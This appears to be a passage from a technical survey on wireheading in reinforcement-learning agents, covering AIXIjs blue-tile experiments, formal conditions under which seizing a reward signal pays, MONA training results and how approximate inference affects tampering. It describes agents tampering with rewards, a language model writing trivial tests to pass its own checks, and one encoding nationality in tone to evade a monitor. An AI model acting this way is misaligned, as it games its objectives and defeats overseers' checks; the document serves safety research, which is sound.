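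For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile to a grid of this kind. An agent that steps on the tile can replace the reward in all its later percepts with the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. The agent planned with ρUCT to a search depth of six. At first it explored the grid, looking for the dispenser. When the blue tile came within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. After reaching it, the agent received the maximum reward for every action and did nothing useful.

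AIXIjs does not use context-tree weighting, which Aslanides considered too slow a learner for a demonstration. Its usual model class has one hypothesis for each place the dispenser could be, and everything else matches the real grid. Aslanides does not name the class he used for the blue tile, but the agent's behavior suggests that its model already included the tile. The agent had never stepped on the tile, yet changed course as soon as its search could reach it. If only the dispenser's position varied, the tile had the same location and effect in every hypothesis, so the agent had nothing to learn about it and only needed to plan a route.

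The size of the reward also made the choice easy. Honest play earns at most about 75 points per step, or 15,000 in a 200-step run. A single step after the blue tile earns hundreds of billions of times as much as an entire honest run, so one simulated future that touches the tile outweighs every other average in the search.

A smaller reward could have changed the outcome. If the tile gave 100 points per step and lay three steps from an agent already on the dispenser, staying would yield about 449 points over the next six steps. Going to the tile would yield 398, because the first two moves would lose one point each and the next four steps would earn 100 each. A planner that searches six steps ahead would stay, although the tile would bring about 4,800 more points over 200 steps. The planner would have to search nine steps ahead to prefer the tile.

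Aslanides acknowledges that the search required so much computation that he had to use a short search depth, and that the effective horizon is much longer for most ways of discounting. At AIXIjs's usual discount factor of 0.99, the first six steps carry only about 6 percent of the total weight.

Another result from the software is a reason not to treat its agents as close copies of AIXI. Two agents that seek surprising percepts collected more reward than the agent that maximizes reward, even though all three had the same prior and planner. Aslanides had expected no other agent to outscore the reward maximizer. He considered a weakness in the planner and a bug in the code, found both explanations implausible, and left the result unexplained.

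### Six ways to wirehead

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) extended AIXIjs to other forms of wireheading in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. AIXI is formally defined as an agent that stands outside its environment and can affect it only through its actions. A partially embedded agent has some of its parts, such as its reward function, inside the environment, where its actions can change them. Majha and colleagues identified six parts that such an agent might corrupt. Aslanides' blue tile already covered one, the reward signal, and Majha and colleagues built new versions of the tile for three others.

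| What the agent corrupts | Effect of the blue tile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Replaces each reward with the largest available number | The agent wireheads |
| Reward function | Assigns the maximum reward to every state | The agent wireheads |
| Observation signal | Replaces later observations with views of reward dispensers | The agent wireheads |
| Observation function | Makes every location look like one with a dispenser | The agent wireheads |
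| Beliefs about the world | No experiment | |
| Rule for updating beliefs | No experiment | |

The reward signal is the number that reaches the agent, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Observations similarly involve data from the sensors and a process that turns the state of the world into that data. Majha and colleagues used causal diagrams to work out which of these an agent has a reason to change. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, a false observation doesn't raise it. If the reward is computed from observations, as they argue it always is in practice, the agent can raise it by falsifying those observations.

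The agents in all four experiments behaved as the diagrams predicted, but the results are not four independent confirmations, because the planner samples percepts from a model and adds up the rewards. The search works the same way whichever part of the code the tile changes, as long as the model predicts high reward afterwards. The theory also predicts that the agent would ignore a tile that changes its observations but not its reward. Including such a tile would make a more informative test, but Majha and colleagues report no such experiment.

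The experiments used grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but with a large enough search depth they wireheaded consistently. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or what depth was enough.

A rough calculation shows why a planner can miss a tile that lies within its search depth. AIXIjs typically runs 600 simulations per decision. Suppose the planner picks simulated actions at random from the five available, and only one route leads to the tile. If the tile is three steps away, each simulation has at least a 1 in 125 chance of reaching it, so at least one of the 600 will almost certainly do so. If the tile is six steps away, the chance that any simulation reaches it is about 4 percent. On open ground, a tile three steps across and three down has twenty shortest routes, and the chance rises to about 54 percent.

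Aslanides found that greater search depth alone did little to improve performance on the ordinary task, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with depth. Wireheading may be easier to find because its reward is so large that one simulation that happens to reach the tile determines the agent's choice, and longer simulations have more chances to reach it.

The two cases without an experiment concern a proposed defence against wireheading. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can close its eyes. In 2012 Bill Hibbard suggested defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its observations, since closing its eyes gives the robot no reason to believe the dirt is gone. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading. It concedes that the method requires an accurate model, but argues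 that agents with inaccurate models would have simpler and more serious problems first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs an agent of this type that deludes itself anyway, because some utility functions directly favor self-delusion. Majha and colleagues raise the separate problem that an agent able to edit its own memory could overwrite its beliefs with whichever ones bring the most reward. They are unsure whether an agent that uses exact Bayesian updating would have any reason to do so.

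### Taking a known option and discovering one

Majha and colleagues state that their agents start out knowing the position of every grid cell except the dispenser. Their experiments therefore share the main limitation of Aslanides' demonstration. The designers put the tampering option into the agent's model, and the agent took it when the planner searched far enough. This is good evidence that an approximate planner will take a known option with a large enough payoff. It doesn't show that such an agent would come up with the option, or test it if the agent were uncertain about it.

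That test is a central step in Cohen and colleagues' argument. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which presents the pessimistic agent described earlier, likewise concludes that a purely Bayesian agent would benefit from experimenting with wireheading if it is unsure what its reward depends on.

AIXIjs could run a test like this. In half of the agent's hypotheses, a blue tile would raise the reward, and in the other half it would do nothing. The agent already experiments in its ordinary task by visiting tiles to find out where the dispenser is. Since the dispenser gives a reward 75 percent of the time, four steps on a tile without a reward rule it out with more than 99 percent confidence. The agent would probably also investigate a blue tile whose effect it didn't know, if the tile were close enough and the possible reward large enough.

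A computable version of AIXI might not intervene in its own reward if it has an unfavorable prior. Aslanides built a version of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, in which the agent believes that the tiles next to it are probably traps. The agent loses one point per step by staying put, but would lose five points per step forever in a trap. It stayed in its corner for the whole run and never learned that the grid contained no traps.

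Agents that use Thompson sampling act on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. If the agent drew a hypothesis that placed the dispenser beyond its search depth, it could not plan a route there and did nothing useful until the next draw. In 50 runs, none found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. An agent could likewise draw the hypothesis that tampering would increase its reward and still be unable to plan the tampering.

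All of these agents choose among hypotheses that a designer wrote. Aslanides also built a more flexible model for agents that don't know the maze's layout, but it classifies every tile as empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. No tile of these types affects the reward the agent gets elsewhere. An agent with this model could step on a blue tile by accident while exploring, but it would have no reason beforehand to expect anything unusual from it.

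MC-AIXI-CTW is more informative about discovery, since its designers did not write hypotheses for a particular environment. Suppose the agent can either work or cover a camera lens, and each reward is either 0 or 1. Its model gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the action affects the reward and that it doesn't. The agent has worked eight times and received a reward of 1 six times. Under both hypotheses, working again then has about a 72 percent chance of a reward of 1. If the action doesn't affect the reward, covering the lens has the same chance. If it does, the estimate for covering the lens is 50 percent, because the agent has never tried it. The average for covering the lens is 61 percent, so an agent that looks one step ahead keeps working.

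If working had been rewarded only twice in eight attempts, the estimates would be 28 percent for working and 39 percent for covering the lens, and the agent would cover it. An agent that looks further ahead has more reason to try this, since it could repeat the action if it was rewarded. But the model would make the same prediction for any other action the agent had never tried. Such an agent could discover tampering by trying things out, but with many untried actions, it would have no particular reason to start with the lens. Cohen and colleagues instead assume an agent that can work out in advance why the lens might matter.

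More experience of honest work would not close this gap. Veness and colleagues prove that the expected total squared error of a Bayesian mixture's predictions never exceeds a limit that depends on the starting weight of the true environment. If that weight is one in a million, the limit is about 14. But this limit, like the guarantee for AIXI's value estimates, covers only the actions the agent takes, so the agent could still be wrong about what covering the lens would do.

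## Planning horizon, discounting and search depth

An agent that knows how to take control of its reward may still leave it alone because the benefit would come too late. The agent may discount later rewards so heavily that they hardly count, or its episode may end before the benefit arrives. It may also give distant rewards full weight but simulate only a few steps ahead, as the AIXIjs agents did. Discounting and episode length are part of what the agent maximizes, so they change which plan is best. Search depth only affects whether the agent finds the best plan, and more computation or a better search method can increase that depth.

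### The effective horizon

A discounting agent gives some weight to every future step. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), and those after the first n steps add up to γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is a fraction γⁿ of the total. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which this fraction falls below a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 percent, it is 459 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and 4,603 steps at 0.999. The 459 steps last less than eight minutes if each step takes a second, but more than a year if each step is a day's work.

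The cutoff is arbitrary, and a large enough reward beyond it can still determine what the agent does. The blue tile's reward in AIXIjs was so large that, at a discount factor of 0.99, it would have been worth going more than 3,000 steps without honest reward to get it. When rewards are capped at 1, as in AIXI, the agent has much less reason to wait.

### A model of a seizure plan

Suppose honest work earns a reward of r at every step, where r is between 0 and 1. The agent could instead spend d steps preparing to seize the reward signal, earn nothing during that time, and then receive the maximum reward of 1 forever. Honest work is worth r/(1 − γ) in total and the seizure is worth γᵈ/(1 − γ), so the seizure pays only if

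$$\gamma^d>r$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per step, intervening in the reward is worthwhile for the agent only if preparation takes at most 10 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, or 105 steps at 0.999.

| Honest reward per step | Longest worthwhile preparation, γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 steps | 692 steps | 6,931 steps |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 105 steps | 1,053 steps |
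| 0.99 | 0 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Effective horizon (1% cutoff) | 459 steps | 4,603 steps | 46,050 steps |

When the honest reward is 0.9 per step, the effective horizon is about 44 times as long as the longest worthwhile preparation, because the agent gives up 0.9 at every step while it prepares and gains only 0.1 per step afterwards. Designers could shorten the longest worthwhile preparation by raising the reward for honest work. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts that preparation to a tenth or less, but leaves little room to reward even better work.

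A short horizon does not protect against an intervention that needs no preparation. When d is zero, the condition is 1 > r, which holds at any discount factor.

In a fixed episode with T steps left and no discounting, seizing the reward earns T − d and honest work earns rT, so seizure is better only if the preparation time d is less than (1 − r)T steps. At an honest reward of 0.9, that means fewer than 100 steps when 1,000 remain, and fewer than 10 when 100 remain. An agent near the end of its episode therefore has little reason to start a long plan. With a constant discount factor, the limit doesn't shrink over time, because the agent always looks equally far ahead.

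### Risky seizures and paid preparation

The seizure might fail. Let p be the probability that it succeeds, and suppose that the agent earns nothing after a failure, perhaps because its operators shut it down. The condition becomes

$$p\,\gamma^d>r$$

Since γᵈ is never greater than 1, the seizure is worth attempting only if its chance of success, p, is greater than the reward from honest work, r. An agent that earns 0.9 from honest work and has an 85 percent chance of success should never attempt the seizure, however patient it is. With a 95 percent chance, the attempt is worthwhile if it takes at most 5 steps of preparation at a discount factor of 0.99, or at most 54 at 0.999.

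This result depends on how bad failure is. If a failed attempt only returns the agent to honest work, the seizure is worthwhile when γᵈ[p + (1 − p)r] exceeds r. A patient enough agent would then accept any chance of success above zero. At a discount factor of 0.999, a 10 percent chance would justify 11 steps of preparation.

The model also assumes that preparation earns nothing, but an agent might keep doing some of its job while it prepares. If it earns s per step during that time, with s no greater than r, the seizure pays when p is greater than r and

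$$\gamma^d>\frac{r-s}{p-s}$$

If an agent is certain to succeed and earns 0.85 during preparation instead of 0.9, intervening is worthwhile when preparation takes at most 109 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, or 1,098 at 0.999. These limits are roughly ten times as long as when preparation earned nothing. If the agent can do its whole job while it prepares, s equals r and the right-hand side is zero, so preparation of any length is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is greater than r.

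A very late seizure adds little to the return, though. At a discount factor of 0.99, a seizure that is sure to succeed after 1,000 steps of preparation, with no reward lost during those steps, raises the return by about four millionths of the highest possible return. The optimal policy includes the seizure, but an agent whose return falls short of the optimum by slightly more than that amount could stay honest.

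### How shallow search reaches distant rewards

A planner with a search depth of one can act as if it had searched to the end of the task, provided it has a good estimate of the future value after each action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training agents to be short-sighted, proves a version of this standard result. If the estimate equals the value of acting optimally from the next state onward, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated future value is optimal for the whole task.

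Suppose that in the seizure model the discount factor is 0.999, the honest reward is 0.9 and the plan needs 50 steps of preparation without reward. Starting now is worth about 951.21, and working honestly for one more step before starting is worth about 951.15. A one-step planner with exact estimates therefore starts at once. But because the difference is only about 0.05, a small error in one estimate could make the agent postpone the seizure at every step and never begin. An agent that learned its estimates while working honestly may also have none that includes the seizure.

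Planners can also look further ahead by searching over larger actions. If "walk to the camera" counts as one action and takes twenty steps, a search through six such actions covers 120 steps. A language model's step might be a whole turn of dialogue, which could contain a long plan. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat choosing a step size as closely related to choosing a horizon.

Replanning after every step further extends an agent's reach, because its search window moves forward with it. Suppose an agent's ordinary work rewards it for gaining access to more and more servers. It could end up a few steps away from the code that records its reward without having planned to get there. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent can find a long plan "by accident" if the early stages are worth taking for their own reward. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate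 search, and unlikely in the real world. They also show that a longer horizon does not always bring more reward. In one three-step example, an agent that optimizes one step at a time earns a reward of 91, while one that optimizes two steps earns −91.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) found in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that many standard test environments require very little lookahead. They use "effective horizon" in a different sense, to mean roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively if it evaluates the state at the end of each search by taking random actions from there. This number does not depend on discounting, and they set γ to 1 throughout.

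"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" presents complete tables of states and rewards for 155 deterministic environments, mostly shortened video games. In 104 of these, an agent acts optimally if it always picks the action that would be best if all its later actions were random. This property held in 80 of the 95 environments where PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy, but in only 24 of the 60 where it failed. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to find the best action if it assumes random actions after that. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. PPO solved this game in under 1.5 million steps of experience, whereas the worst-case bound for a game of that length is about 10²⁵.

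Random play can reveal the value of an action even when the reward comes much later. Suppose every correct action adds a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end of the episode. A correct first action still raises the average final score under random play, so a one-step search finds it however long the episode is. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode.

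A plan to tamper with the reward could be hard or easy for shallow search to find. If the plan takes ten exact moves, with five actions available at each, random play after the correct first move will complete the other nine about once in two million attempts. The search is much easier if partial progress is rewarded or if many different sequences of moves reach the reward signal. Laidlaw and colleagues studied deterministic environments, and their measure does not account for what an agent can transfer from one situation to similar ones. Their results are good evidence against equating shallow search with short-sightedness, but the study did not test whether shallow search finds tampering.

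### Short horizons and the cost of experiments

Cohen's argument about myopia concerns an earlier stage, when the agent decides whether to test the proximal hypothesis. The first section's condition for a worthwhile test also applies to an agent that discounts future reward over an infinite horizon, with γ/(1 − γ) replacing the number of remaining steps. If controlling the signal would add 0.3 per step and running the test reduces reward by 1, the agent needs a credence in the hypothesis of at least 0.33 percent at a discount factor of 0.999, 3.4 percent at 0.99 and 37 percent at 0.9. At 0.5, the test isn't worth running even if the agent is certain that the hypothesis is true.

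These figures assume that control begins right after the test. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.7 from honest work, has a discount factor of 0.99 and would need more than 35 steps without reward to take control. It would not take control even if the test confirmed the proximal hypothesis, so the test has no value to the agent. A short horizon can therefore remove the reason to run the test as well as the reason to take control.

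Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about using myopia as a remedy. An obvious drawback is that a strictly myopic agent has no reason of its own to invest in work that pays off later.

### The boxed episodic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) works out the details of the sealed enclosure mentioned earlier. Its agent, BoMAI, shares a locked room with a human operator and plans over a whole episode, but it maximizes only that episode's reward. If someone presses the button to open the door, the agent receives zero reward for all the remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens. Any power the agent gained in the outside world would therefore come too late to increase the reward it maximizes.

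BoMAI's designers point out a gap in this reasoning. The agent might settle on the proximal hypothesis that the reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. It could then persuade the operator to start a process, after leaving the room, that later changes that number. The short episode limits which rewards BoMAI maximizes, but it does not rule out this hypothesis.

The proposed solution is a prior that penalizes memory use. Each model of the world gets a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs to predict events within an episode. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens. If β is one half, 40 extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a trillion.

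Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that, as β approaches zero, it becomes nearly certain that BoMAI will eventually settle on models in which its actions cannot affect its current rewards through the outside world. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true model. They support this assumption with indirect evidence that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. The algorithm is also far too computationally demanding to run.

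BoMAI could still influence the operator inside the room, and it has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Its designers accept this because they expect that people can discover and correct such deception over later episodes.

### Training one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of myopia, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), on agents that people can train. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early action if it leads to a high reward later. MONA reinforces each action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be, which the overseer makes without seeing the outcome. Successful tampering therefore doesn't reinforce the earlier actions that secretly prepared for it.

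Their clearest test of reward intervention uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the reward for the second box always exceeds the penalty for the extra steps, and blocking the camera is optimal whenever the agent can finish the plan.

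Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from 1 to 50, with a hard cutoff instead of a discount. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent learned the intended behavior. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it tampered. This fits the seizure model, in which longer preparation requires more patience. But a developer who doesn't know the easiest way to tamper can't tell how short the horizon must be to prevent tampering.

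MONA also worked when Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that had already learned to tamper by always blocking the camera. Training replaced that policy with the intended behavior, so a failure to discover tampering can't explain the result.

In two further experiments, the researchers trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, and most of its reward depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. They prompted it to program badly so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests but higher on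 a separate set that it had not written.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA-trained model stayed at about 0.4. The task mainly tests whether a model evades a monitor, so it is weaker evidence about reward intervention than the camera experiment.

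MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In one variant of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision, which then served as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality. This follows from the same mathematics that lets a one-step planner act optimally, because a score based on real outcomes estimates future reward and so brings distant consequences into a one-step objective.

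Even with good approval, MONA does nothing to prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, since the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports a large performance loss of this kind. Its agents, which learned from trained approval models, never tampered but did much worse at the task. These were small pilot runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps, and the agents could barely push a box into a hole, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence that the method prevents it.

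### Myopic learners that act on later reward

Setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee that an agent will be myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays each round against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current round and raises it in the next. An agent that maximizes only its present reward should always defect.

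Agents trained with simple learning algorithms defected. But they often learned to cooperate under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but the selection between learners was based on performance after many rounds, by which time the cooperators had benefited from their earlier cooperation.

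Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, sometimes cooperated without any such selection. Habit is one possible explanation. Suppose cooperating lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next reward by 2. A learner that tends to repeat itself receives about 1 per round during a run of cooperation and about 0 during a run of defection. If it ignores its previous action, it may attribute the difference to its current action and estimate that cooperating raises the current reward.

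Krueger and colleagues remedied the problem in this test by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training produced systems that changed their users' interests sooner and more, making the users easier to predict. None of these agents tampered with a reward signal, but the same selection could favor tampering that increases reward only after a delay. A developer who trains many myopic agents and keeps those with the best long-run results would be applying this selection by hand.

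## Approximate inference over rival explanations of reward

An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis no credence has no reason to test it, however far ahead it plans. AIXI gets its credences from exact Bayesian updating, which takes far too much computation for large sets of hypotheses, so practical agents use approximate inference. Two agents with the same prior and evidence can therefore behave very differently if their approximations differ. One might never touch the reward signal, while the other tampers with it when an exact reasoner would have kept working.

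### What exact updating preserves

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, μdist and μprox assign every percept the same probability, so the ratio is 1 at each step. If the odds start at nine to one in favor of μdist, they are still nine to one after a million such steps.

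The dogmatic prior described earlier persists for the same reason. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proves that an agent's most likely models come to predict the results of its own policy correctly. But an honest agent can reach that point without ruling out either hypothesis, because the two differ only in their predictions about actions it doesn't take.

Honest work can even raise the agent's credence in μprox. Suppose the prior gives μprox 1 percent, μdist 9 percent, and the remaining 90 percent to hypotheses that experience later rules out. The agent's credence in μprox then rises to 10 percent without the agent running any test.

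The odds stay fixed only if the two models' predictions match exactly, and an approximate model may make small errors. Suppose the agent's version of μprox gives each percept 0.1 percent less probability than its version of μdist. After 5,000 steps, odds of one to nine for μprox will have fallen to about one to 1,300, although nothing the agent saw favors either model over the other. An equal error in the other direction would raise the odds just as fast.

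### A test with 36 steps to spare

One example can show what each approximation does. An agent has credence 0.1 in μprox and 0.9 in μdist. Honest work earns 0.8 per step under both hypotheses. Covering the lens earns 1 per step if μprox is true and 0 if μdist is. The agent can uncover the lens at any time.

With n steps left, honest work earns 0.8n. If the agent covers the lens for one step, it expects to earn 0.1 on that step and then knows which hypothesis is true. It will earn 1 per step from then on with probability 0.1, and 0.8 per step with probability 0.9, an average of 0.82. The test is worth running if

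$$0.1+0.82(n-1)>0.8n$$

which holds when n is greater than 36. For an agent that discounts future reward over an unlimited life, the equivalent condition is a discount factor above about 0.972.

For any credence p below 0.8, the test is worth running if n is greater than 1 + (0.8 − p)/(0.2p). At a credence of 0.01, more than 396 steps must remain, and at 0.4, more than six. An approximation that changes p therefore also changes how many steps must remain for the test to be worth running.

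### Keeping only the best hypothesis

The simplest substitute for exact inference is maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, in which the agent plans as if the most likely hypothesis were certain. Such an agent sees no value in any experiment. In the example, it plans with μdist alone and expects a reward of 0 from covering the lens, so it never runs the test, even with a million steps left.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes such an agent as close to optimal and predicts that it will outperform humans on most tasks. This is plausible for tasks where ordinary work reveals which explanation of reward is correct, but the MAP agent can be permanently wrong when only a deliberate test would reveal it.

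If the agent stores the second-best hypothesis, μprox, and keeps updating its weight, the approximation may only delay the intervention until an accident provides evidence against μdist. Suppose a sheet of paper with a 1 on it falls in front of the lens and the agent receives a reward of 1. μdist is now ruled out, μprox is the best hypothesis, and the agent keeps the lens covered from then on.

MAP inference can also make an agent intervene sooner. An exact planner with a credence of 0.6 in μprox keeps working when it has one or two steps left, because covering the lens would earn 0.6 on average at the first step and there is too little time to recover the loss. A MAP agent treats μprox as certain, so it covers the lens even at the last step.

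Whether a MAP agent runs the test also depends on how its designers divide up the hypotheses. Suppose μdist has a weight of 0.3 and seven versions of μprox have 0.1 each, one tying reward to the camera image, another to the signal in a wire, another to a memory cell, and so on. All seven predict that a card in front of the lens will raise the reward. An exact planner adds their weights to get 0.7 and runs the test even with only two steps left. A MAP agent compares the hypotheses individually, so it picks μdist and never runs the test.

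### Fitting a simple distribution

Variational inference replaces the true posterior, the distribution of credence after the evidence, with the closest member of a simpler family. If the family can give any weights to μdist and μprox, nothing is lost. The trouble starts when a hypothesis is a region in a continuous space of model parameters and the family contains only bell curves with a single peak. The usual measure of distance between the approximation q and the true posterior p is

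$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(\theta)\,\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The measure heavily penalizes q for putting weight where p has almost none, but hardly penalizes it for missing a small peak. Suppose the posterior has two well-separated peaks of the same shape, one for μdist with 90 percent of the weight and one for μprox with 10 percent. A bell curve that matches the larger peak has a distance of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. One that matches the smaller peak has a distance of about 2.3, and one stretched over both does badly because most of its weight falls in the gap.

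The best fit therefore gives μprox almost no credence, and the agent behaves like the MAP agent. But programs usually find the fit by adjusting gradually from a starting point. If they start near the smaller peak, they may settle there, and the agent then believes μprox with near certainty and tampers at once. A family of distributions with two peaks could avoid both errors.

### Thompson sampling

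A Thompson sampler can still act on the less likely hypothesis, because it picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences. If it picks again at every step, it has a 10 percent chance per step of drawing μprox and covering the lens. The chance that it does so at least once in ten steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

This chance is the same whether the agent has ten steps left or ten thousand. With ten left, an exact planner would never run the test. By sometimes running it, the sampler loses about 0.39 of the 8 points it could expect from honest work. With a thousand steps left, the exact planner tests immediately, whereas the sampler works honestly for an average of nine steps first. Thompson sampling therefore hastens intervention when little time remains and delays it slightly when there is plenty.

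The delay can be much longer if the agent draws less often. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyzes an agent that follows each drawn hypothesis for a full effective horizon before it draws again. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a cutoff of 1 percent, this horizon is 459 steps. The agent in the example would then work honestly for about 4,100 steps on average before it first drew μprox. Even if its first step with the lens covered earned nothing, it would keep the lens covered for the remaining 458 steps, unless its designers let it redraw early.

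Leike and colleagues construct a case in which this agent never stops experimenting, even though it approaches the optimum in the long run. A valuable path is locked at first, and for every step k there is a hypothesis that the path opens after step k. A failed attempt rules out only the hypotheses under which the path should already be open, so the agent always has some chance of trying again and does so infinitely often. A sampler that considers hypotheses such as "covering the lens will start to produce reward next month" would likewise keep trying to tamper.

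Another of their examples has one safe option that yields a reward of 1 − ε and n others, exactly one of which yields 1 while the rest yield nothing. For instance, an agent might know that one of 100 possible ways to tamper works, but not which one, while honest work yields 0.995. With a discount factor of 0.99, an exact planner stays with honest work and forgoes half a point over 100 steps. The Thompson sampler tries about 50 methods before it finds the right one, and loses about 50 points. Here the approximation leads to a lot of tampering that an ideal reward maximizer would consider wasteful.

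The sampler's behavior also depends on what its designers count as one hypothesis. Leike and colleagues point out that the class can include the weighted average of all its environments. An agent that draws this average acts as an exact planner would. If the average has a weight of 0.99 in the example and the two original hypotheses share the rest in the same proportions, the agent's overall predictions don't change. But with ten steps left, its chance of testing drops from 65 percent to about 1 percent.

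### Small ensembles

An agent can also draw several hypotheses once, discard the rest, and plan with the average of those it kept. If it keeps five, counting duplicates, the number of copies of μprox among them determines its credence in μprox.

| Copies of μprox among five | Probability | Credence in μprox | Runs the test if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0 | Never |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0.2 | More than 16 steps remain |
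| 2 | 7.3% | 0.4 | More than 6 steps remain |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | 0.6 or more | At least 3 steps remain, or fewer |

An agent with a five-member ensemble cannot have the correct credence of 0.1, so it either never tests or tests sooner than it should. With 20 steps left, an exact planner would keep working, but 41 percent of these agents would cover the lens.

Larger ensembles reduce the problem, but an ensemble must be very large to be likely to include an improbable hypothesis. To have a 99 percent chance of including μprox at least once, the agent needs 44 draws if its credence in μprox is 0.1, and about 4,600 if its credence is 0.001. Planners that sample possible futures face the same difficulty. If each of 600 simulations draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's credences, a hypothesis with a credence of 0.0001 has about a 6 percent chance of appearing at least once.

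These figures assume independent draws, but designers often build an ensemble by training several copies of one neural network from different starting points. If the architecture favors one explanation strongly enough, all the copies may learn it, and adding more won't help.

### A missing hypothesis

If an agent's model class lacks μprox, no evidence can lead the agent to believe it. Suppose μdist allows a 1 percent chance that the camera misreads the box as a 1. If the agent starts with odds of 1 to 9 for μprox against μdist, a single reward of 1 under a covered lens raises those odds to about 11 to 1. If μdist is the only hypothesis, the agent attributes the reward to a misreading. Ten such rewards in a row would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ under μdist, but the agent's credence in μdist would still be 1.

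Leaving out μdist has the opposite effect. The agent is then certain that covering the lens will increase its reward, so it has nothing to test and covers it immediately, even with one step left. Ordinary model-based reinforcement learners can easily be in this position, because their models predict the reward they will receive and need not represent what the reward was meant to measure. The agents in AIXIjs were probably in this position too, if every hypothesis they considered gave the blue tile the same effect.

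An agent without an explicit proximal hypothesis may still cover the lens simply because it has never tried that action, as in the earlier MC-AIXI-CTW example.

### Pessimism as a deliberate departure from Bayes

The approximations so far are meant to save computation, but the pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* departs from Bayesian planning by design. It judges each plan by its worst case among the most likely models, using enough of them to cover more than a chosen fraction β of the total weight. When β is close to 0, it keeps only the most likely model and is a MAP agent.

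In the example, neither the pessimistic agent nor the MAP agent ever tests. They differ when the credences are reversed, with 0.9 on μprox and 0.1 on μdist. The MAP agent tampers immediately. So does an exact planner, because covering the lens earns 0.9 on average at the first step and honest work earns only 0.8. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 keeps both models. Honest work guarantees it 0.8n over the n remaining steps, whereas a single test could leave it with 0.8(n − 1) if μdist is true. It therefore keeps working for any n, as long as μdist has a weight of at least 5 percent.

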